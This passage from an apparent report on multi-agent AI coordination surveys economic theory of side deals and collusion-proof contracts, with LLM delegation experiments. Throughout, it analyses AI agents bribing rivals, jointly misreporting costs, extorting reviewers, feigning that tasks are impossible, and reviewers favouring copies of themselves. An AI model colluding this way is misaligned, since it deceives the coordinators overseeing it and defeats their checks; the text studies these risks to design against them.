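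B can recover even that loss if A can put down a deposit. If A pays 1.14 in advance and receives 7.14 on success, an able A nets 6 and a weak A nets 1 on average. B's expected payoff is then 3, the same as if it had known A's type. However, few agents in current products own anything they could deposit.

Uncertainty about ability thus rules out some forms of contract, but the view is wrong if it implies that all deals fail whenever a flat fee does. Payment by results requires someone who can tell whether the task succeeded. If B alone decides, B can save 6 by calling a success a failure.

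Payment by results also exposes A to bad luck. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, describe a model by Jeroen Suijs and colleagues in which partners can divide risk separately from reward. If $X$ is the uncertain result and $\mathbb{E}X$ its average, partner $i$ receives

$$d_i + r_i\,(X - \mathbb{E}X),$$

where $d_i$ is a fixed amount and $r_i$ is the partner's share of the good or bad luck. An agent that can't afford a loss could take $r_i = 0$. In the example, however, that would turn A's pay back into a flat fee, and the able type would drop out. Protecting A from luck and finding out whether A is any good are conflicting aims.

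The problem is mainly that A knows its own type and B doesn't. If A didn't know its type either, it would expect to give up 3.5 and produce 6.5, so B could offer a flat fee of 3.5 and keep 3. Better self-knowledge among AI agents can therefore make simple contracts fail.

### Teams whose members disagree about each other

With more than two agents, each has to decide whom to join and on what terms. The ordinary core assumes that everyone knows what each group could earn. *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) drops this assumption. Each agent knows its own type and has beliefs about everyone else's, and these beliefs may differ. Since nobody knows what a job will bring in, team members agree on shares of the result instead of fixed sums. They also agree in advance on what the team will do.

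Suppose agent $i$ is in team $C_i$, which has chosen action $\alpha$, and is due a share $r_i$. By its own beliefs, it expects the team to earn $Q_i(C_i, \alpha)$. The arrangement is in the weak Bayesian core if there is no group $S$ with an action $\beta$ and new shares $r'_i$ for which

$$r'_i\,Q_i(S, \beta) > r_i\,Q_i(C_i, \alpha) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

In other words, no group exists in which every member, judging by its own beliefs, expects to do better. The strong Bayesian core takes the point of view of a single agent with a proposal in mind. An arrangement is in it if no agent can think of a group and terms that, by that agent's own beliefs, would make it better off and leave no other member worse off. (A third variant, the strict Bayesian core, appears in the same line of research.)

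Chalkiadakis and Boutilier illustrate the model with a good carpenter who needs an electrician. Together they can attempt an ambitious project, worth 1,000 if it succeeds, or a moderate one, worth 500. Their chances depend on the electrician:

| Electrician | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% |
| Bad | 10% | 70% |

The carpenter thinks one electrician, Eve, is good with probability 0.5, medium with 0.3 and bad with 0.2. An ambitious project with her is worth (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2) × 1,000 = 540 on average, and a moderate one is worth 415. The other electrician, Finn, has probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the same levels, so the best project with him is worth 430.

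Whether Eve joins depends on her opinion of the carpenter. Suppose he expects the ambitious project to bring in 540, but she doubts his ability and expects only 300. If he could earn 250 elsewhere, he needs at least 46 percent of the proceeds. If she could earn 200 elsewhere, she needs at least 67 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't agree. If Eve shared his estimate, she would accept as little as 37 percent, and they could agree on a split that benefits both. Her low estimate keeps them in the existing arrangement even though a better one is available. The view predicts this kind of stability, which is not evidence that the coordinator's assignment is a good one.

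Uncertainty about ability can also produce side deals that shouldn't happen. If two agents overrate each other, they will form a team that neither would have joined with accurate beliefs.

A stable arrangement in this sense is also a plausible result of bargaining. In *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007) prove that if the Bayesian core is non-empty for the whole group and for every smaller group, the matching bargaining game has an equilibrium that leads to an arrangement in the core. Such equilibria are hard to find, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use an approximate method in *Coalitional Bargaining with Agent Type Uncertainty*. This suggests that real agents would at best come near these equilibria.

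### Learning about partners

Agents that work together repeatedly can find out how good their partners are. Suppose the carpenter and Eve attempt the ambitious project after all, and it fails. A good electrician fails at it 20 percent of the time, a medium one 60 percent and a bad one 90 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Eve is good drops from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.22,$$

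and the other two possibilities rise to 0.39 each. The best project with her is now the moderate one, worth about 391, so the carpenter will prefer Finn at 430. If Eve is in fact good, one unlucky job has cost her a partner.

Learning also gives agents a reason to accept deals that look poor at first. Suppose the carpenter already works with an electrician he knows has medium ability, and each job with him is worth 400. A newcomer is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. A first ambitious project with the newcomer is worth only 310 on average, but it succeeds 31 percent of the time, and after a success the next one is worth about 642. After a failure, the carpenter can return to his old partner. Over two jobs, the trial brings in about 785, compared with 800 for staying with the old partner. Over three jobs, it brings in about 1,260, compared with 1,200. The trial is worthwhile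 only over three or more jobs, so how long agents expect to work together affects which deals they will try.

Working this out exactly for many agents and jobs is impractical, and Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compare several shortcuts. An agent can ignore the future, treat each partner's most likely type as certain, or look one round ahead. It can also assume that one job with a partner would reveal the partner's type completely, and estimate the value of that knowledge. This knowledge has value only if it would change the agent's choice, by showing that a neglected partner is better than the current favourite or that the favourite is worse than the next best.

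Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested these methods in simulations. *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, 2007) describes the design of early versions, in which five or ten agents formed teams over 500 rounds, with 30 runs per setting. Some groups started with no idea of each other's types, and others with wrong beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier report that one method did consistently well, while looking a single round ahead gave only crude estimates of long-term value. Agents could earn good rewards even when their teams never became stable. They could also use what they had learned about a partner on one task when they met that partner again on another.

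Limiting negotiation also reduced rewards, even among agents that knew everything about each other. Five such agents earned a total of about 184,000 under full negotiation but about 140,000, roughly a quarter less, when each round of team formation allowed only one step of proposals.

These results weaken the view for agents with a long shared history. However, the simulated agents were simpler than language models, and the simulation leaves out much of what makes bargaining difficult. The agents learned only from the results of jobs, which nobody could fake, and drew no conclusions from what others said or proposed while negotiating. Many AI agents also lack the history that the method requires. A subagent that starts with an empty context and ends with its task has no later jobs in which to use what it learns, unless the system keeps records that later agents can read.

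### What a proposal gives away

An agent that receives an offer should ask why the other agent is making it. Suppose B has opened the files for task X and knows whether it is easy or hard. B would need 3 units of effort if X is easy and 9 if it is hard. A would need 2 units if it is easy and 8 if it is hard, so handing X to A saves 1 unit either way. A hasn't seen the files and thinks the two cases are equally likely.

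B offers A 5.5 to take task X. If X were easy, B would do it itself for 3, so A can infer that X is hard. A would therefore lose 2.5 by accepting, even though the offer is above its average cost of 5. Unless it learns more, A should turn down anything below 8. If X is hard, the two can still agree on a price between 8 and 9. If X is easy, B would pay at most 3, and the deal fails even though both would gain, because A can't tell whether B is offering so little because X is easy or because B wants to get rid of a hard task cheaply.

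In 1978, Robert Wilson gave the classic account of what groups can do in such cases. He defined two versions of the core, which *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* (Dutta and Vohra, 2003) describes as opposite extremes. In the coarse core, agents share no information, and a group can break away only on the basis of facts that all its members already know. In the fine core, agents can pool any information before deciding.

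Under the coarse rule, A and B need terms that suit B whether X is easy or hard and that suit A on average. No single price works, because B will pay at most 3 for an easy task and A wants at least 5. They could set a separate price for each case if someone could check afterwards which case it was, as Wilson assumed. Under the fine rule, B tells A that X is easy and they agree on 2.5. Dutta and Vohra object that this relies on claims nobody has reason to believe. Here, B would also like to pay 2.5 if X were hard, so it has a reason to say X is easy in either case.

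Their own version, the credible core, lies between the two. An agent's claim counts only if the agent would gain from the proposal when the claim is true and wouldn't gain when it is false. In one of their examples, a trader offers to deliver half a unit of a good that it owns in only one situation, so the offer proves which situation it is in. B could similarly attach a test run that only an easy version of X would pass. In the example of hidden ability, A can prove its ability by offering to put down a deposit of 2 and take 8.5 on success. An able A would end up with 6.5, which is more than its other work brings in, while a weak one would average 0.55, which is less. Without a deposit, A can't prove its ability through its fee, since any success fee that satisfies an able A also satisfies a weak one.

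However, a credible proposal can weaken the bargaining position of the agent that makes it. In another example by Dutta and Vohra, an object is worth either 10 or 5 to a buyer, so an offer of 5.1 shows the seller that it is worth 10, and the seller may hold out for more. An agent that reveals how much it needs a deal may lose much of the gain from it, so some agents will prefer to keep quiet.

This theory gives the view mixed support. Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, report that Wilson proved that the coarse core is never empty for the exchange economies he studied, while the fine core can be. In those economies, if agents can't share information, there is always some arrangement that no group will leave, but if they can share it freely, there may be none. That fits the idea that ignorance keeps agents in place. But Wilson didn't require that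 agents have a reason to report honestly. Rajiv Vohra later added this requirement and found economies in which even the coarse core is empty, so ignorance doesn't guarantee stability. Forges and Serrano also describe newer versions of the core, in which agents learn from who accepts a proposal and nobody decides in advance how much they share.

A proposal to change the rules also reveals something about what the proposer knows. Holmström and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, show that everyone may vote to replace a rule even though it is efficient given what each of them knows. They call a rule durable if it withstands such votes, and prove that efficient durable rules exist.

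Inference can protect an agreement, as it does with the rule that A and B adopted before they knew their costs. Suppose A then learns that its cost is 0.9 and B learns that its saving is 0.1. Each expects to lose about 0.08 under the rule and would like to scrap it. But they won't swap with or without the rule, so its only effect is that A pays B 0.15, and scrapping it would help A at B's expense. If A proposes to scrap the rule, B can infer that A's cost is above about 0.59. B then expects to receive about 0.07 under the rule, so it refuses.

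People often miss inferences like these, and AI agents may too. If A accepts 5.5 for task X without asking why B made the offer, A makes a deal that the theory rules out and is worse off for it. The view therefore predicts few side deals only when agents are suspicious enough of offers. Naive agents may make many side deals, including many bad ones.

### Whether peers know more than the coordinator

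The most important reply to this view is that the coordinator may be uncertain too. When agents can't judge each other's abilities, the coordinator may not be able to either, and a poor assignment leaves more to gain from trading. In the uniform example, a coordinator that knows neither $c$ nor $v$ has no basis for ordering the swap and misses the whole gain of 1/6. The agents recover 84 percent of that gain, though each knows only its own number. A coordinator that knew both numbers would have made the swap itself, leaving nothing to recover.

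The same comparison applies to ability. Suppose giving a task to the right one of two agents is worth 10 more than giving it to the other. The coordinator picks the right agent 70 percent of the time, so the average gain is 7. If the agents then move the task whenever they disagree with the coordinator's choice, the average gain depends on their accuracy instead. It rises to 8 if they are right 80 percent of the time and falls to 6 if they are right 60 percent of the time. Agents that knew they were less accurate than the coordinator would leave the task where it was.

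Agents have more recent knowledge of their own tasks, but the coordinator sees more results. In the model by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, each agent observes only the outcomes of its own team, so if ten agents work in pairs, each sees one outcome per round while a coordinator could see all five. The coordinator should therefore learn what each agent is generally good at faster than any of the agents do. Agents are most likely to improve on its assignment when they know facts that are too recent or too specific to appear in its records.

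## Whether a coordinator can make side deals unprofitable

Suppose three agents can do a task at costs of 4, 6 and 10. The coordinator doesn't know these costs, so it asks for bids, gives the task to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. An agent acting alone has no reason to lie, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it gets if it does. With honest bids, the cheapest agent wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2.

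The cheapest agent can earn more by bribing the runner-up to bid 10. The coordinator then pays 10 for the same work, and the two agents share the extra 4. With a bribe of 2, the winner earns 4 and the runner-up earns 2 instead of nothing.

To do this safely, the briber has to know both rivals' costs. If it mistakenly bribes the agent whose cost is 10, the price stays at 6 and the bribe is wasted. If the third agent's cost is 6.5 instead of 10, the price rises by only 0.5, and a bribe of 2 loses money. The briber could promise half of any increase in the price, but only the runner-up knows what it would have bid. The runner-up could claim 4.5 instead of 6 and collect 2.75 rather than 2.

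### Rules that withstand any bribe

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if no agent gains by lying on its own and no two agents both gain when one pays the other to lie. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the payoffs of two agents, a bribe from $j$ to $i$ can benefit both whenever some false report by $i$ raises $u_i + u_j$. In the auction, the runner-up earns nothing whether it bids 6 or 10, so even a tiny bribe will change its bid. The rule could prevent this only by leaving the winner equally well off whichever of the two the runner-up bids.

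Schummer proves a similar result for any setting with finitely many possible outcomes where agents' valuations can vary without gaps. Under a bribe-proof rule, no agent's payoff can depend on what another agent reports. This rules out competitive bidding, in which an agent is supposed to lose the job if a rival bids lower.

Some useful rules are bribe-proof. In one of Schummer's examples, a worker may turn on a noisy air conditioner after paying the neighbour exactly what the noise costs. But if agents can care strongly about every possible outcome, including who does the other tasks, a bribe-proof rule has to ignore their reports altogether. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

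Coordinators don't need to prevent every bribe. Suppose a coordinator offers a task at a fixed price of 7 to one agent after another until one accepts. The first agent has a cost of 6, so it can earn 1 by accepting. Another agent has a cost of 4 and could earn 3, so it can pay the first agent 2 to decline. The coordinator pays 7 in either case, and the bribe moves the task to the cheaper agent.

The drawback of a fixed price is that the coordinator has to choose it without bids. A price of 7 is 1 more than the honest auction would have cost, and at a price of 3 nobody accepts. Yet the coordinator may have no alternative. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies a buyer of many identical units and finds that if the suppliers can exchange both money and units, only a fixed price per unit withstands collusion.

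Fixed prices work less well when the coordinator hands out something scarce, such as computing time. A group can claim slots that its members barely need, crowd out other agents, and pass the slots to whichever member values them most. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, propose using a classifier to predict which bidders are colluding. Their auction sets a price using only the bids of those not suspected, serves those bidders first, and offers whatever is left to the suspected colluders at the same price. If the classifier is right, nobody gains by bidding falsely. Missing a colluder does less harm than wrongly flagging an honest bidder.

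### When agents have to guess each other's costs

Schummer's condition best fits agents that know each other's costs and trust each other. Agents that don't know each other's costs would need a conditional deal, such as "if your cost is 6, bid 10 and I will pay you 2". An agent whose cost is 10 could then claim that it is 6, bid 10 as it would have anyway, and keep the 2. According to Schummer, Jacques Crémer showed that this problem makes some rules for choosing between two outcomes safe against pairs of agents. None of the rules Crémer studied is safe against groups of three, but any deal among three gives two of them a reason to cheat on it.

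An ordinary auction can be vulnerable to side deals even when bidders don't know each other's values. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002) studies two bidders who know only their own values, one of whom can pay the other to stay out. In a version of the model adapted to a coordinator buying work, each agent's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the coordinator pays 1 if only one agent bids.

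Suppose one agent can offer a bribe of exactly 0.2. In one equilibrium, it makes the offer if its cost is below about 0.76, and the other agent accepts if its cost is above about 0.21. The two make a deal 60 percent of the time. The coordinator's average payment rises from 0.67 to 0.88, and about 15 percent of the time the more expensive agent gets the task. An equilibrium without bribes also exists, but it depends on the other agent drawing implausible conclusions from an unexpected offer.

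### A contract designed with side contracts in mind

A coordinator that expects side contracts can choose its payments accordingly. The standard model for this comes from Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*. As Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, sets it out, two agents make parts that are useful only together, and each has a low or a high cost that only it knows. Events then unfold in this order:

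1. The coordinator offers a contract that fixes the amount of work and each agent's pay for every possible pair of reports.
2. Each agent accepts or refuses. If either refuses, the job is off.
3. A third party, which knows neither agent's cost, proposes a side contract. The agents are to report their costs to it, and it decides what they tell the coordinator and which agent pays the other.
4. Each agent accepts or refuses the side contract. If either refuses, both deal with the coordinator on their own.
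5. The agents report, do the work and settle the payments.

The third party that arranges the side deal doesn't have to exist. It represents the best agreement that any bargaining between the agents could produce, so a contract that withstands it should also withstand cruder attempts at a side deal. In this model, the third party maximizes the agents' total payoff under three constraints: each agent must do best by telling it the truth, each must expect at least as much as it would get by refusing the deal, and the side payments must add up to zero because the third party has no money of its own.

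A contract is collusion-proof if no side contract within these limits gives the agents more than they already get. The coordinator loses nothing by considering only such contracts. If it expects a certain side contract, it can write the result into its own contract, so the agents gain nothing by making a side contract themselves.

Laffont and Martimort find that when the agents' costs are independent of each other, the coordinator can prevent collusion and still get as much as it would if side contracts were impossible. Jeon points out that in this setting, the result would hold even if the agents knew each other's costs. The coordinator has enough freedom in setting payments to remove every gain from a joint lie.

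Under anonymous contracts, a coordinator can't tailor each agent's terms to its identity. Laffont and Martimort (1997) treat these contracts separately and find that collusion under them can harm whoever sets the contracts. A coordinator that applies one pay rule to a pool of interchangeable workers, or reads unsigned reports from a shared file, is close to this case.

The model also assumes that the agents keep to the side contract, even though no court would enforce it. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Tacit Collusion*, note that this assumption relies on an unspecified story in which the agents meet repeatedly.

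### Selling the project to the group

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, extend the result to a wide range of tasks, costs and numbers of agents with a method they call selling the firm. The coordinator takes a fixed profit and leaves everything else to the agents, so its profit stays the same whatever they agree on among themselves.

In Che and Kim's opening example, a buyer needs one job done, and each of two agents has a cost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the buyer pays 2/3 on average, but if the agents collude, the price rises to 1. Che and Kim instead have the buyer pay a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, which then pays the winner's bid to the winner for doing the job. In equilibrium, an agent with cost $c$ bids $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}c$, so the cheaper agent still wins.

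In one example, two agents with costs of 0.2 and 0.8 bid about 0.57 and 0.77. The second agent receives 0.67, pays the first 0.57 to do the work and keeps 0.1. The first earns 0.37 after its cost of 0.2. Together they earn 0.47, which is the payment of 0.67 minus the lower cost. No side contract can increase this total, because the buyer's payment is fixed and the agent with the lower cost already does the work.

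The problem is harder when the coordinator's best rule deliberately leaves some worthwhile work undone. Suppose the job is worth only 1 to the coordinator. Its most profitable rule is then to have the job done only if at least one agent's cost is below 1/2, although the job is worth doing at any cost below 1. This rule keeps payments down because an agent that asks for too much may get no work.

If the coordinator sells the project, the agents own what is left over and would like to do the job every time. They fail because they don't know each other's costs either. To get honest reports from its members, the group has to give them extra pay, just as the coordinator would:

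| Average per job | Planned rule | Always do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job minus its cost | 7/12 | 8/12 |
| Coordinator's fixed profit | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Left for the agents | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Extra pay needed for honest reports | 2/12 | 4/12 |

Doing the job every time adds 1/12 to what the agents have to share but 2/12 to what honesty costs them. They would be 1/12 short, and nobody will make up the difference. Che and Kim liken this to the shortfall that Myerson and Satterthwaite found in bargaining between a buyer and a seller, except that here the coordinator creates it on purpose. In general, the coordinator sets the agents' payments $t_i$ so that

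$$\sum_i t_i = v(q) - \rho,$$

where $v(q)$ is what the outcome is worth to it and $\rho$ is the average profit it would make without collusion. Its profit $v(q) - \sum_i t_i$ is then always $\rho$.

A coordinator often doesn't know which agents are colluding. Che and Kim show that when agents' costs are independent, it needs to identify only two of the colluders. Those two take on the risk of what the coordinator owes all the other agents. Each of the other agents must be willing to take part and report honestly no matter what the rest report. Otherwise, a group could profit at the expense of agents outside it.

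The method can leave agents with a loss. When the two agents' costs are 0.7 and 0.9, the losing bidder receives 0.67 but has to pay 0.73. In the second example, the agents owe the coordinator 5/12 even when neither does the job. Che and Kim acknowledge that risk-averse agents would want compensation, and agents without money couldn't pay. The coordinator also has to know how likely each cost is, which is hard when the agents are new models or the tasks are unfamiliar.

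### Agents with similar abilities

So far, the agents' costs have been independent. When costs are correlated, the coordinator can check each agent's report against the other's. Suppose each of two agents has a cost of 4 or 9, equally likely, and their costs match 90 percent of the time. An agent with a cost of 4 could claim 9 and be overpaid by 5. To prevent this, the coordinator attaches a bet to every claim of 9. The agent gets an extra 0.625 if the other also reports 9, and loses 5.625 if the other reports 4.

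An honest agent with a cost of 9 breaks even on the bet, since 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.1 × 5.625. A liar with a cost of 4 expects to lose 0.9 × 5.625 − 0.1 × 0.625 = 5, which cancels its gain from lying. The coordinator can therefore pay each agent just its cost on average. The bets have to be larger when the agents' costs are less correlated. The penalty rises from 5.625 to 15 if the costs match 60 percent of the time, and to about 128 if they match 51 percent of the time.

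The bets fail completely if the agents agree to always report 9. Each then receives 9.625 whatever its costs, and can see that the deal is good without learning anything about the other.

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, study two agents with positively correlated types who share a public good. The coordinator could get the ideal outcome if the agents didn't collude, but to prevent collusion it has to accept a less efficient one. This loss of efficiency shrinks as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

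Che and Kim find that two agents are a special case. With two agents and two possible costs each, the coordinator chooses eight payments, which must meet twelve conditions for it to sell the project and keep everyone honest. Adding a third agent with three possible costs raises the number of payments to 36 but the conditions only to 29. With three or more agents, the method works for almost any pattern of correlation. If there are exactly three, at least one must have more than two possible costs. This result covers only deals among all the agents. Whether the coordinator can stop two out of many agents from colluding when costs are correlated, and how much that would cost it, is an open question.

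Agents built on the same model have almost perfectly correlated general ability, but this is easy to discover, because a coordinator that tests one copy learns about them all. Their remaining private information is mostly what each copy has read. If they have worked on unrelated files, this information may be close to independent, which is the favourable case. The most awkward case is two copies that have read the same long file. Both know that the next task is easy, and each knows that the other knows, but the coordinator knows neither of these things. It would do better to ask for evidence, or to give the file to a third agent that has no contact with them, than to compare the two copies' reports.

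Jeon reaches a more hopeful result for agents that can't take losses. The coordinator can't make these agents accept large bets, so it falls short of the ideal outcome even without collusion, and collusion can do less damage. Jeon proves that the coordinator can prevent collusion without ending up any worse off, whether the correlation is positive or negative, although strong positive correlation requires an extra condition on the probabilities.

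With strong positive correlation, the most profitable contract orders less output from one low-cost and one high-cost agent than from two high-cost agents. A mixed pair would therefore like to report two high costs. But this would give high-cost agents more work, which increases what a low-cost agent can earn by posing as a high-cost one. The third party would have to pay a low-cost agent more for an honest report than the joint lie brings in, so the deal fails.

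### Deals that come before the contract

In all these results, each agent accepts the coordinator's contract before the agents talk to each other. This order affects whether they sign up. An agent with a cost of 0.9 expects to earn 0.005 from Che and Kim's fixed-price auction, so it signs up if it decides alone. If it first learns that its only rival has a cost of 0.7, the two can see that they would lose a combined 0.03, so both stay out. The same happens whenever both costs exceed 2/3, which is one time in nine.

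AI agents in a closed system usually can't turn down a job, but they may be able to avoid it by reporting that the task is impossible. Agents that belong to outside companies can decline. The fixed-profit method is therefore safest when the coordinator can commit the agents before they see the details of the task.

*Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020) analyses side deals made before the parties decide whether to take part. A coordinator buys from an agent and can also consult an expert who knows something about the agent's cost. The agent and the expert already know each other, so they can agree on whether to take part as well as on what to say. Under certain conditions, this leaves the coordinator worse off than it would be without collusion. Consulting the expert is still generally worthwhile, but less so if the expert cares about the agent's welfare, because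 that makes it easier for them to agree. An AI reviewer that favours copies of itself would pose the same problem.

Early deals aren't always harmful. Mookherjee and colleagues report that two later auction studies, one by Gregory Pavlov and one by Che and Kim, found that the seller could do as well with collusion as without it when bidders' values varied continuously.

The assumption that a neutral third party writes the side contract is also unrealistic. Usually one of the agents makes an offer, which may reveal what that agent knows. *Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem* (Quesada, 2004) replaces the third party with an agent that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other. If the offer comes after both agents have signed up with the coordinator, the coordinator still loses nothing, even when the proposer can commit to punishing a refusal. The coordinator does lose if the agents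 make the deal before signing up and the proposer can punish a refusal. Its best response is then to give the likely proposer a higher expected payoff than the other agent.

The threat of punishment can make an agent accept a side contract it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a reviewer expects to earn 3 by doing its job honestly. Normally it would turn down any side contract worth less than 3. If the worker can credibly threaten to file a false complaint that would reduce those earnings to zero, the reviewer may accept a contract worth almost nothing.

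Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, find that the balance of bargaining power between the worker and the supervisor matters to the coordinator only when extortion is possible. In that case, a supervisor with less bargaining power than the worker is useless, because the worker can take everything the supervisor would gain and in effect dictate its reports. A supervisor with more bargaining power can still be worth hiring.

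Mookherjee and Tsumagari cite two reforms that fit this pattern. In an experiment in India in 2009–10, some firms had their pollution auditors assigned at random instead of choosing them. The new auditors reported more pollution, and actual pollution fell. In Italy, randomly assigning the auditors who check town budgets led to higher property tax revenue and larger surpluses, especially in places with a higher risk of corruption. The human auditors in these cases may have wanted repeat business from the firms or mayors that picked them. A freshly started AI reviewer may have no such interest, but a worker that can choose its reviewer could still pick one it expects to be lenient.

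### One agent as general contractor

Selling the project and betting on reports both require agents that can lose money. Most agents in current products can't, unless their owners cover the losses. Fixed prices work even when agents can't lose money, and so does paying one agent for success and letting it hire the other.

*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies this last arrangement. An architect draws up a plan, and a builder works from it. The builder can see whether the plan is good, but nobody else can observe either one's effort. Neither has any money, so the coordinator can't fine them. Two AI agents could be in the same position, with one writing a specification and the other writing code from it.

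Suppose effort costs each agent 1. The project succeeds 80 percent of the time if both work, 40 percent if only one does and 20 percent if neither does. To motivate the builder, the coordinator must pay it at least 2.5 when the project succeeds, because the builder's effort raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. That costs the coordinator 2 on average. If the builder reported honestly on the architect, the coordinator could pay the architect just enough to cover its effort, and both would work for a total of 3. But an architect that doesn't work can bribe the builder to report that it did.

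The coordinator can instead promise the builder 3.75 for success and let the builder pay the architect. The builder offers the architect 1.25 of this for a good plan and keeps 2.5. After the cost of its effort, the builder earns 1 on average. If it didn't pay for a good plan, it could earn at most 0.75, and only by not working either. Both agents therefore work, and the coordinator pays 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 on average, the same as with honest reports.

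This works less well when good planning is expensive. If the architect's effort costs 3, the builder is tempted to save that money and work from a poor plan. The coordinator then has to offer the builder 7.5 for success, or 6 on average, compared with 5 if the builder reported honestly. Baliga and Sjöström find that the architect can be the better contractor when its own effort is the expensive one and a good plan makes the builder's effort more productive. A good plan then lowers the pay the builder needs, and the architect keeps the difference.

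If the builder could bear losses, the coordinator could sell it the project. If success is worth 10 more to the coordinator than failure, the builder would receive 4 for a success and pay 6 for a failure. With a 0.8 chance of success, it would receive 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 on average. This equals the two agents' total effort cost, at 1 each, so the builder's inability to pay a fine costs the coordinator 1.

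Baliga and Sjöström also describe a way to make promises of bribes less credible. The coordinator pays random wages in secret, and sometimes pays nothing. An agent that owes a bribe out of its wage can then claim that it wasn't paid. They doubt that a court could enforce random wages, but a program that keeps the agents' accounts could easily pay them, as long as the agents can't prove to each other what they received.

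In the model in *Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998), two agents have private costs. A coordinator that can deal with each agent separately does at least as well by contracting with both directly as by hiring one as a general contractor that subcontracts to the other. Delegation has an advantage only when limits on communication force the coordinator to use anonymous contracts. A general contractor and its subcontractor have different terms by design, which restores some of the flexibility that anonymity takes away.

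The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Baliga and Sjöström show only that delegation can match direct contracts when agents collude, and with the secret wages they propose, direct contracts do better. Che and Kim conclude that, with independent costs, collusion adds nothing to the case for delegation. With or without collusion, delegation does as well as direct contracts only if the coordinator sees what each agent produced and the contractor commits to the job before hearing from its subcontractors.

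When a contractor can talk to a subcontractor before accepting a job, the contractor's profit margin becomes a problem for the coordinator. Suppose a job is worth 1 to the coordinator and the agent's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the coordinator offers the agent 1/2 directly, the agent accepts half the time and the coordinator earns 0.25 on average. Suppose the coordinator instead promises a fixed price to an expert who knows whether the agent's cost is above or below 1/2, and lets the expert hire the agent. The expert offers the agent less than it receives, so the agent refuses more often. Even at the best price for the coordinator, 0.625, it earns only 0.14 on average. It can't recover the expert's margin through an entry fee, because the expert would stay out whenever the job didn't cover the fee. Mookherjee and colleagues prove that in their model such delegation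 never benefits the coordinator, however well informed the expert is.

Other models are more favorable to delegation. Leonardo Felli suggests using it to reward an agent that walks away from a side deal. Agents reveal information to each other when they negotiate a deal, and an agent with authority over the job can profit from that information without completing the deal, so others are reluctant to approach it. In Asseyer (2020), *Collusion and delegation under information control*, the coordinator also decides how much the supervisor knows, and delegating is then best if the supervisor has a large budget or the work has little value. With AI agents, the coordinator usually sets the supervisor's budget too, so it can decide on the budget and the delegation together.

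## How well AI agents judge ability and bargain over hidden costs

In experiments, language models judge their own chances of success badly, so a coordinator that keeps good records may know more about an agent than the agent does. Most economic models of side deals assume instead that an agent knows its own ability exactly.

### What coordinators know about workers

In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the simplest form of the assignment problem, with a table of random costs in each prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the lowest-cost assignment, which the researchers computed with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard fast method for this problem. Larger models generally did better. Some answers were invalid because they gave one agent two tasks, left out a task or made up a lower cost.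 These errors matter little if the coordinator leaves the matching to a program.

In a harder experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned the work of up to three agents in a simulated kitchen, where they had to fetch ingredients, cook and deliver dishes on time. The agents ran on models of different strength, and the planner struggled when it had to infer from events which agents were good. When the researchers gave it a single number for each agent, the success rate of that agent's model, it planned better and the teams completed more orders per dollar, especially if they included weak workers.

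*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger group of eleven models from seven vendors on long tasks, and each model could hand parts of its work to any of the other ten. The researchers had already measured every model on separate tasks, so they could check whether each subtask went to the peer that had scored best on the skill the subtask seemed to need. A random choice would be right about 10 percent of the time.

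| What the delegating model could see | Share of subtasks sent to the best peer |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Descriptions from public sources, in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two AI judges, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Test statistics, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Test statistics, only on request | 29.5% |

Even with the best information, models picked the top peer only 29.5 percent of the time. This somewhat overstates their mistakes, because the ranking of peers was itself uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's 82 percent pass rate for following policies came from just 11 tasks, so a peer ranked second may have been the best. The 29.5 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 122 delegations.

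Better choices didn't improve the final results. The models delegated at most 0.41 times per task on average, so even a perfect choice of peer could have changed few outcomes. Gao and colleagues estimate that giving every task to the best peer would raise success by 15 to 31 percentage points, but they present this as an optimistic upper limit. Some models also favoured peers from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 chose them 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, while Anthropic's models showed no such preference.

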